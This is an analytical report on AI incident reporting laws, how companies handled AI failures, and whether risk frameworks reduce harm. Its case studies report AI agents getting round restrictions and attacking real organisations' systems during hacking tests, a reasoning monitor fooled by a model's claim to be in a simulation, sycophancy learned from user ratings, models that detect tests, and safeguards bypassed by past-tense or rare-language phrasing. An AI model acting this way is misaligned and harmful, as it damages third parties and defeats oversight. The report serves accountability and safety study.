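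Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the state laws may not have required a report. Three of the four categories require kinds of actual harm that did not occur. The fourth requires that all the conditions about deception be met. The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide this or just used every available means to finish the task. The exception for tests arguably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

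Arnold and Llerena argue that these laws put the steps in the wrong order. A developer must file a report only once it knows that a model was deceptive or that the public is at greater risk. It often can't know either until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the AI Act required this but may not cover future incidents. Euractiv reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that the company had not reported two other episodes. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May and looked for ways to exploit a security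 flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such attacks.

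### How many reports exist

Neither the EU nor California appears to have published a total number of reported incidents. The Hugging Face report is the best-documented filing, but a single known report is little evidence of how often incidents happen. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected. The Commission would not have needed to ask if the companies' formal reports had given it a full picture. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, which should provide the state's first official count.

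### Compulsory or voluntary reports

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that companies know far more than governments about what their models do, and have reasons to withhold bad news. Arnold and Llerena add that a voluntary system penalises openness, since a company that describes its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. The RubyGems episode supports them, because the public learned of it from outside researchers about four months later.

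People who favour voluntary reporting often point to aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This gives pilots a good reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

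The comparison with aviation is useful, but it doesn't support a purely voluntary system. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and airlines must report accidents. It also mostly covers individuals, whereas AI reporting laws apply to companies. A company that could avoid all penalties by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the next failure. It would be better to protect the engineer who reports a problem and treat a company's prompt report as a reason for a smaller fine.

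NASA also cannot punish a pilot, while the AI Office receives reports and investigates the companies that send them. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and is now under investigation, so other developers may conclude that reporting is risky. However, staying silent would have done little to protect OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

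### Near misses

The case for reporting near misses is strongest for catastrophic risks, because regulators would usually learn of an actual disaster from the news anyway. Arnold and Llerena want the most worrying events, such as theft of a model or loss of control, to be reportable even when they cause no harm.

The best objection to requiring reports of every near miss is the number of reports. The retailer's checking program stops 450 wrong refunds a year, and each is a near miss. If 10,000 similar retailers reported every one, a regulator would receive 4.5 million reports a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 220 full-time staff, and the reports would mostly confirm that checking programs work.

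This justifies leaving out trivial near misses, but not all near misses. The retailer could report yearly totals for stopped refunds and file an individual report only if the harm could have been serious, for example if a stranger could briefly have opened every customer's record. Arnold and Llerena make similar proposals for developers, including periodic, aggregated and anonymised reports for less urgent events. During an emergency, a company could send a short notice and provide the details after dealing with the problem.

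### Confidentiality and the public's right to know

Companies want incident reports kept secret because the reports can contain trade secrets, customers' data and descriptions of weaknesses that attackers could use. Confidentiality may also make reports more candid. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

But secrecy can make reports useless. A state agency may lack the expertise to understand a report or the authority to act on it, and Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing information about how developers use their models internally. They also point out that much of the best analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from outsiders, including academics and employees of rival companies, who could contribute only because OpenAI had published a summary.

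People harmed by an AI incident have a stronger claim to be told about it than people who are only curious. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool can't challenge the decision without knowing about the bias, and they won't learn of it from a confidential report to a regulator. Regulators could publish the product's name, the kind of harm and the dates immediately, but keep the technical details of a weakness secret until the company has fixed it. This would reveal little to attackers and let other companies using the same model check for the same fault.

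## How companies have responded to AI failures

Reporting laws have produced few public records so far, so researchers studying how companies respond to AI failures rely mostly on news articles. The broadest study to date, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), examined 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository, and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them.

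### Responses in the news

For each entry, the researchers took the first news article that the collection linked to the incident. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read the article and listed every step anyone took after the incident. In 2,803 articles, it found either no AI incident or no response. The model then gave each remaining entry up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response, grouped into eight categories.

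Four of the categories come from an earlier MIT classification of 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. They are governance, technical and security measures, operational processes such as monitoring, and transparency. Popchanovska and colleagues added the other four because many responses in the articles did not fit well into the first set.

| Added category | Example | Share of classified entries, depending on the collection |
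|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order in 2023 | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | A US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | 33.5–44.6% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 | 12.6–15.8% |
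| Avoidance and denial | A company says it obeyed the law and refuses to withdraw a system | 3.3–4.4% |

Between 53% and 62% of the entries had at least one response from these four categories. The published frameworks mostly list actions an organisation can plan and take itself, but courts, regulators and customers decide for themselves when to act. A retailer that copies its response plan from a framework may therefore have no instructions for handling a regulator's letter.

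The legal figure includes lawsuits and investigations that have just begun. The financial category covers withdrawing products from sale as well as compensation, so well under one in six entries may report compensation. The most common single response was an investigation, which appeared in 30% to 43% of entries.

Popchanovska and colleagues warn that the articles rarely mention internal fixes, such as retraining a model or changing how staff monitor it, while lawsuits and fines are public. Their figures include promises as well as completed actions. They also stress that the data do not show whether any response reduced harm.

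Relying on the first article probably adds another bias, because that article can't cover what a company does later. If a newspaper had reported the retailer's refund fault on the Saturday morning, the study could have recorded that the retailer turned off refund conversations, which counts as a restriction. It would have missed the repair and the compensation, because the article could not have included the software rule that engineers added by Wednesday or the payments to the 11 customers.

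The labels also involve a lot of judgement. When two people independently labelled 300 of the entries, they chose exactly the same labels for only 27%. The language model matched one person's labels on 48% of the entries and the other's on 55%. Broad comparisons, such as legal action being far more common than denial, should hold despite this disagreement, but small differences between categories may not.

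### Denial and delay

Denial is probably more common than the 3% to 4% reported in the study. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that a company that says nothing rarely gives journalists anything to write about. Denial is also hard to recognise. At least one of the two human labellers marked 42 entries as denial, but they agreed on only 20 of them.

The category covers companies that publicly reject responsibility, deny that harm occurred or refuse to act, as well as those that an article describes as staying silent about a known harm or delaying their response. A company that disputes some technical details while fixing the problem does not count. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by withholding information that regulators, courts and managers act on. This is plausible, though they did not test it.

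A company can fix its product but still refuse to help the person the product harmed. An Air Canada representative admitted that the airline's chatbot had given a passenger misleading information, and the airline said it would update the chatbot. But it refused to give the passenger a refund and argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument.

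Some denials are justified, and the study does not separate these from false ones. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, it also said it believed it complied with data protection law. A company that thinks a regulator is wrong should be free to say so, and OpenAI's statement did not delay the block.

### Cruise and the missing fact

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her too. According to Cruise, the vehicle misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She was seriously injured.

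After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company's staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in meetings with regulators. Connection problems prevented some regulators from seeing the crucial part, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself", according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, quoted in Fortune (2024). Cruise showed journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on blaming the human driver whose car had hit the pedestrian first. WardsAuto's *Cruise 'Misled' Frisco Robo-Taxi Accident Investigators* reports that the company did not correct its press statement even after it had the full video.

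California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, according to Luu's condensed version of the investigation report. Cruise then paused its driverless services everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise's incomplete account of the crash contributed to the suspension, although a full account might not have prevented it, since the car had dragged an injured woman along a street.

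The investigators interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Rogerson (2024) reports in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* that they blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude. They found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the law firm represented both Cruise and its parent company, GM, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The report is therefore much better evidence about Cruise than about GM. Smith also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a written report to the federal road safety agency, which makes a deliberate plan to hide it less likely.

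A response plan could have prevented much of this by requiring one named person to tell each regulator the worst known fact in plain words, then confirm in writing that the regulator had understood it. Video is useful evidence, but an unreliable connection makes it a poor way to deliver bad news.

### OpenAI and the testers' doubts

OpenAI responded much faster when its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had missed a chance to prevent the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. The only warning came from expert testers, who had vague doubts about the update. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests and user trial had gone well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

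OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial when staff tested them alone but had combined badly. During training, a model learns to write replies that earn high scores, called rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

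OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and many users complained. Late on Sunday, after the company's monitoring also showed a problem, staff changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours. On Tuesday chief executive Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

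The worst behaviour therefore lasted about three days and the whole episode about five. Although this was quick for a company, it was a long time for a product with 500 million users. If one user in 100,000 had acted on a reckless suggestion, that would have been 5,000 people.

OpenAI published a first explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. In the second explanation, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to announce even subtle updates, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the measured results looked good. The last promise addresses the actual mistake, but it will be the hardest to keep, because testers will often have vague doubts and the measured results will probably be right most of the time.

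### Grok and the warning to users

In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the clothes from photographs of real people. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports that some of the images showed children.

At the start of January, X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Users who made sexual deepfakes were responsible for them, but X and xAI controlled the tool, and punishing a user afterwards does not undo the harm to the person in the picture.

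NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X also said Grok's image tool would no longer undress real people in places where this is illegal. Someone in a country with a strict law can still be the victim of a user in a country without one.

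The restrictions came within days of the formal investigation. Ofcom was not solely responsible for them, since the UK government and campaigners were also pressing X at the time. But its threat was serious because it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

The formal process has been much slower than the public pressure. Ofcom must publish a provisional decision and let X respond before it can make a final one. As of February, it had not issued any notice that X or xAI had broken the law, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request*. It published another update on the case on 14 October 2026, nine months after the investigation began. The UK's data protection regulator is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

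SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that one of Ofcom's questions is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. An assessment of an image tool that accepts photographs of real people should have identified the risk of sexualised images, because people had for years used other software to make fake nudes. If X did identify this risk, the more important question is who accepted it.

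### Anthropic and the incidents nobody had noticed

Anthropic found its failures by looking for them. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, it began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

- On 23 July staff began the search, found signs of trouble and stopped all hacking tests.
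- On 24 July they identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs.
- On 27 July they notified the testing partner, Irregular, and the three organisations whose systems the models had entered, though they could not reach one of them.
- On 30 July the company published its findings.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test computers were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and the models attacked real systems. In the incident with the greatest impact, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data.

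The response took a week, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test records, and only after the tests had finished. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face, they might all have stayed unaware for much longer.

Anthropic had to correct its account twice. In August, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, staff realised that their earlier search had missed some tests with internet access. One of these tests contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. Staff found the error because an outsider was about to examine the evidence, which is a good argument for independent investigations.

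The second correction concerned the cause. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, a fault in how the model itself behaves. That judgment relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, where the models often wrote that their surroundings were simulated. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote. Ezell and colleagues had given the same warning a year earlier.

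Closing the open connection would not be enough, because the model's behaviour was also a problem. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, the model Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still far too often to rely on their judgement.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until new rules were in place. Testers must now confirm that a test is properly isolated before it begins, and a monitor must watch it as it runs. Testers must also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, because that may be false.

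These measures have limits too. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a test, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic has hired METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to records and staff. The investigation is important because nearly everything the public knows about the incidents comes from Anthropic.

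### The four responses compared

| Case | What revealed the problem | Time from first known harm to main containment | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | The crash, then the full video | 22 days | California, then Cruise in other places |
| GPT-4o | Users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring | 3 days to the first measure, 5 to the full rollback | OpenAI |
| Grok | Public reports | At least 2 weeks | X, under pressure from regulators and government |
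| Anthropic's tests | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About 6 months | Anthropic |

The times measure different things. Cruise's car injured the pedestrian within moments, and another car could have made the same mistake during the 22 days. Grok could harm new victims on each day of delay. Anthropic's models stopped after 10 to 34 hours in each test, but the affected organisations could not repair the damage until somebody told them about it.

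In the last three cases, at least part of the first warning came from outside the company, through complaints, journalists or a competitor's disclosure, even though these companies had far more engineers than the retailer. This supports giving customers an easy way to report problems and suggests that a company should search its own records whenever a competitor announces a failure.

All four companies could have stopped their systems earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped theirs within about a day of recognising the problem. X knew about the images for at least ten days before it said it had blocked them, and Cruise kept its California permit until the state took it away. Cost may explain part of the difference. Anthropic was stopping internal tests, which earn no money, and OpenAI could give its users the previous model, but Cruise would have had to take its taxis off the road. The four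 cases are consistent with companies delaying when stopping is expensive, though they can't prove it. They also strengthen the case for giving the decision to someone whose budget it doesn't affect.

The first public account was also incomplete in at least three of the cases. Cruise left out the dragging, OpenAI's first explanation gave little detail, and Anthropic's was too favorable to its models. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily corrected their accounts within days or weeks, which did them much less damage than Cruise's silence did. A response plan could make such corrections routine by requiring the company to label its first statement provisional and set a date for the next one.

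It is hard to tell whether any of the companies followed a prepared plan. OpenAI changed the model's instructions first and then restored an earlier version. That order was sensible, and staff may have rehearsed it. Anthropic stopped its tests, identified the victims, notified them and then told the public. Neither company mentions a written response plan in its main account of the incident. X's early warning to users gives no sign that anyone had planned how to switch off the image feature. Cruise staff did meet with regulators, so a plan that only told them whom to contact would not have helped.

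Even if OpenAI and Anthropic did have better plans, they may have acted faster because they could change or stop their systems remotely and had large technical teams. To test whether plans speed up responses, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without them, including incidents that never reached the news.

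## What is known about the effect of frameworks on AI harm

The best evidence that AI risk frameworks work would be a measured fall in harm, such as fewer wrong refunds or leaked addresses among the companies that adopt them. Little evidence of that kind exists, but it is possible to look separately at each step by which a framework should reduce harm:

1. The company carries out the practices it has adopted.
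2. Those practices reveal real hazards.
3. The controls that the company chooses reduce the harm from those hazards.
4. Total harm falls, instead of moving to other people or other products.

Suppose the retailer does 60% of the work its framework recommends, doing all of it would uncover half of the harm, and the controls prevent three-quarters of the harm uncovered. Harm then falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 22.5%. If a third of the prevented harm reappears elsewhere, the net fall is 15%. These numbers are invented and real steps are less independent, but the example shows how a framework could achieve little even if no step failed completely. The retailer would also have done some of this work without a framework, so only part of the 15% would be due to the framework.

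### Policies that companies do not test

The evidence on the first step comes mostly from surveys by firms that sell audits and advice. In September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises the answers of the 202 respondents, all from US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Almost all (98%) said their company had a formal AI policy, but 26% said it could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its systems.

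Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of 202 respondents knew that their company had bypassed its own governance process to deploy AI faster. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. In a March poll of technology companies, EY (2026) found that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight.

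Organisations practise their response plans even less. Grant Thornton, which also sells audits and advice, surveyed nearly 1,000 US business leaders in early 2026. Nearly three in four organisations were testing or using autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a plan for AI failures.

Companies may also misjudge how ready they are. O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, reports a survey by Schellman, the audit firm that Desai heads, of 525 US professionals. While 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, only 57% had a formal AI governance policy and 44% had incident procedures for AI. At least 17% must therefore have expected to pass without a formal policy, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. In the same survey, 27% called their programme fully mature. The article's headline claim that only 27% "actually are" ready is too strong,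 because a company can pass an audit with minor faults in its programme.

All three firms profit if companies worry about these gaps, so their figures may be too high. But the figures could also be too low, because respondents were describing their own employers and may have been reluctant to admit that their company ignores its rules. Answers also varied by job. In Grant Thornton's survey, 39% of technology chiefs said their workforce was fully ready for AI, compared with 7% of chief operations officers. The surveys are good evidence that many companies have policies they do not follow or test, but they don't reliably show how many.

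### Scores for frontier safety frameworks

Researchers can at least compare what developers of the most capable models have promised. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

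SaferAI also calculated that an imaginary company matching the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated risk tolerance, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
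| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the company publishes | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy ordinary practice from banks or airlines without new research. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most scored close to zero for looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance.

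These scores rate companies' written frameworks, and nobody has shown that companies with higher scores cause less harm. A score of 34% doesn't mean a company is twice as safe as one that scores 17%, and a careful developer could have a vague framework. SaferAI acknowledges that written commitments may not match practice, that it graded the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that the criteria come from.

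The scores are still relevant to the first step, because outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise is specific. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company can keep such a promise by briefly considering a pause and then continuing development.

### Commitments that companies can withdraw

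A company can also weaken or drop a voluntary framework whenever it wants. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company with the highest score, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

A serious argument for such a change is that a pause by one company could leave the public no safer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Those competitors could then release equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. On this view, only a rule that binds every developer would help.

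But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others. SaferAI found that several frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. A promise to pause is also most valuable when pausing is expensive, which is when a company has the strongest reason to withdraw it. Anthropic's decision means that nobody can estimate the future effect of a voluntary framework from its current text alone.

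### Whether the work finds real hazards

In EY's September survey, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, the most encouraging figure on the second step. Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions.

This suggests that companies that look for problems usually find some. It doesn't show how many problems the reviews missed, or how serious the ones they found were. An out-of-date form and an assistant that can open every customer's record could both count. EY sells such reviews, and companies that already suspected trouble may have been more likely to order one.

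Reviews can also come too late. Klokner writes in *AI in the Audit Room* (2026) that internal auditors often find AI errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

Tests before launch are meant to prevent this, but they miss a lot. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". In a study they describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or supporting conspiracy theories, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. A retailer that made its assistant friendlier and repeated only its usual tests could miss the same problem. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities may stay hidden until after release.

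### Whether the controls work

The evidence is strongest for individual controls, because a company can measure an error rate with and without one. Some of the best published figures concern ChatGPT conversations in which users showed signs of suicidal thinking. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI data to estimate that about 60% of the default model's replies in these conversations were undesirable until July 2025. The estimated share fell to about 20% in August, when a new model arrived, and to about 8% from October, after an update.

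That is a large improvement in a serious problem, even considering that OpenAI did the testing and chose difficult conversations. But it doesn't show that a framework was responsible. OpenAI's staff may have acted because of a risk assessment, news reports of deaths, the lawsuits that followed, or their own concern.

Other controls are easier to defeat. Bengio and colleagues report that people can get past some safeguards by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data. They judge that safeguards are improving overall, but find it hard to predict whether the safeguards will protect against more capable systems. A control that passed a test last year may therefore need retesting.

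### Harm that moves elsewhere

A company's count of AI incidents can fall without the public being any better off. Suppose the retailer decides that complicated questions about returns are too risky for its assistant, and sends 5,000 of these conversations a month to its clerks. The assistant, with its checking program, misstates the policy once in 10,000 conversations. If the clerks misstate it once in 500, mistakes in these conversations rise from one every two months to ten a month, but the retailer records fewer AI incidents because the mistakes are now made by people.

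Misuse can also shift between models. If one developer's model refuses to help a fraudster, they can try another. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that users can remove these models' safeguards more easily. They also mention the risk that companies will move to countries with weaker rules.

None of the surveys or scores above measures how much harm shifts in these ways. Measuring it would require data from the clerks, the competitors and the downloaded models, which a company's incident log does not contain.

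### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

If frameworks worked, it might seem that the number of reported incidents should fall. But good risk management includes looking harder for incidents, so the number can rise when things are getting better. Suppose the retailer adopts a framework, adds a "report a problem" button and starts checking samples of conversations:

| | Year before | Year after |
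|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 100 | 80 |
| Share that the retailer detects | 20% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 40 |

Since the retailer adopted the framework, harm from its AI has fallen by a fifth, but reports of incidents have doubled. Someone who looked only at the reports could conclude that the AI had become more harmful. A competitor that removed its report button would seem to be improving because it would receive fewer reports.

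Even with perfect detection, a fall of 20 or more would happen by chance about 7% of the time if the true rate of harm had stayed the same.

The count also needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations in which harm could have occurred. If the assistant handled twice as many conversations in the second year, a 20% drop in the count means a 60% drop in harm per conversation. Companies rarely publish such figures. Mengesha and colleagues therefore warn that a raw count mixes how often people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often that use causes harm. McGregor of the AI Incident Database is one of the researchers making this criticism.

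According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases built from news articles also overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or widely spread harms. For example, news outlets will probably report a chatbot's role in a teenager's death but not 600 wrongly refused refunds.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters by comparing 2024 with 2025 for chatbots that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in the United States, or failed to discourage them:

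| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harmful events described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
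| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The rise in the second row comes almost entirely from two entries that each covered many cases. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

The last two rows show that the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while the share of these conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%. A regulator would need to know both figures, because chatbots became safer per conversation while more people came to harm. The estimates are rough, since they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a probability of only 58.6% that harm per conversation fell as use grew.

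This approach works less well for deliberate attacks, because nobody records most failed attempts. When Mengesha and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the data were too poor to show a trend. They add that testing a framework requires matching data to the period in which a particular policy took effect, which would be hard with current data.

### Comparisons between companies

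None of the studies and surveys above compares harm before and after companies adopted a framework, or between adopters and similar companies without one. The nearest comparisons are of business results. EY (2025) reported that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees had seen gains in revenue, cost savings and employee satisfaction. These gains are self-reported, and a profitable company can more easily afford a committee. Grant Thornton, which also links good governance to better results, warns against treating its correlations as evidence of causation.

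A simple comparison of incident counts could easily make frameworks look harmful. In Schellman's survey, 78% of organisations with mature AI governance had AI agents in production, compared with 22% of those whose governance was still developing. If a well-governed company's agents did ten times as much work as another company's, with half the error rate, it would have five times as many incidents. A Grant Thornton partner observes that companies also tend to add safeguards after something has gone wrong, so adopters may include many companies with a history of incidents.

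A better study would follow similar companies that adopt a framework at different times, and would measure harm the same way at each. This is practical for common errors. The retailer's checking program should cut wrong refunds from 1 in 2,000 conversations to 1 in 8,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need roughly 35,000 conversations from before the program starts and 35,000 from after, or about 11 days' traffic each time. They would also have to make sure that the supplier had not changed the model in between.

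Rare disasters are much harder to study. If a framework halved the yearly chance of a large data leak from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 companies in each group for a year to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Frontier frameworks address catastrophes that have not yet happened, and there are only about a dozen companies to compare.

### The defenders' reply

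Supporters of frameworks can fairly answer that it is too early to expect results. The oldest main frameworks date only from 2023, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not started. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since other industries have had decades of practice.

Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed research published before December 2025, are similarly cautious, finding "limited evidence" on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that leading developers have adopted voluntarily. They are also uncertain how useful new rules on transparency and incident reporting will be in practice, because the rules are so recent. Neither finding means that the measures have failed. Policymakers risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act now and leaving people unprotected if they wait for proof.

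The reply is persuasive about long-term effects and rare disasters, but less so about everyday errors, which companies could have been measuring since 2023. If companies adopt frameworks without first recording how often their products cause harm, the evidence will still be missing in 2036, because researchers will have no earlier figures for comparison.

Regulators could help researchers measure the effect of frameworks by requiring companies to report error rates in a standard way before new duties begin. In the EU, where duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, researchers could compare systems launched shortly before that date with those launched shortly after. The comparison would be imperfect because companies with the riskiest systems have the most reason to launch early and avoid the duties.

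The retailer can install the refund checker without waiting for that research, because it can find out within weeks whether the checker works. It has much less evidence that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would protect its customers, so it should be more cautious about paying for one for that reason.

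## Evidence from workplace safety, pollution control and cybersecurity

Nobody has measured how an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate affects a company's customers, but researchers have studied similar instruments in older fields, including workplace safety certificates, government factory inspections, private pollution audits and cyberattack rehearsals. The measured effects range from a 28% fall in some injuries to no detectable change.

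### Safety certificates and the employers who seek them

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required certain processes but set no limit on harm.

Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because careful employers are more likely to seek a certificate. This is a selection effect. The work of earning and keeping the certificate could also prevent injuries, which is a treatment effect. An invented example shows how to separate the two:

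| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Year before certification | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that get a certificate | 45 | 30 | −33% |
| Factories that do not | 60 | 50 | −17% |

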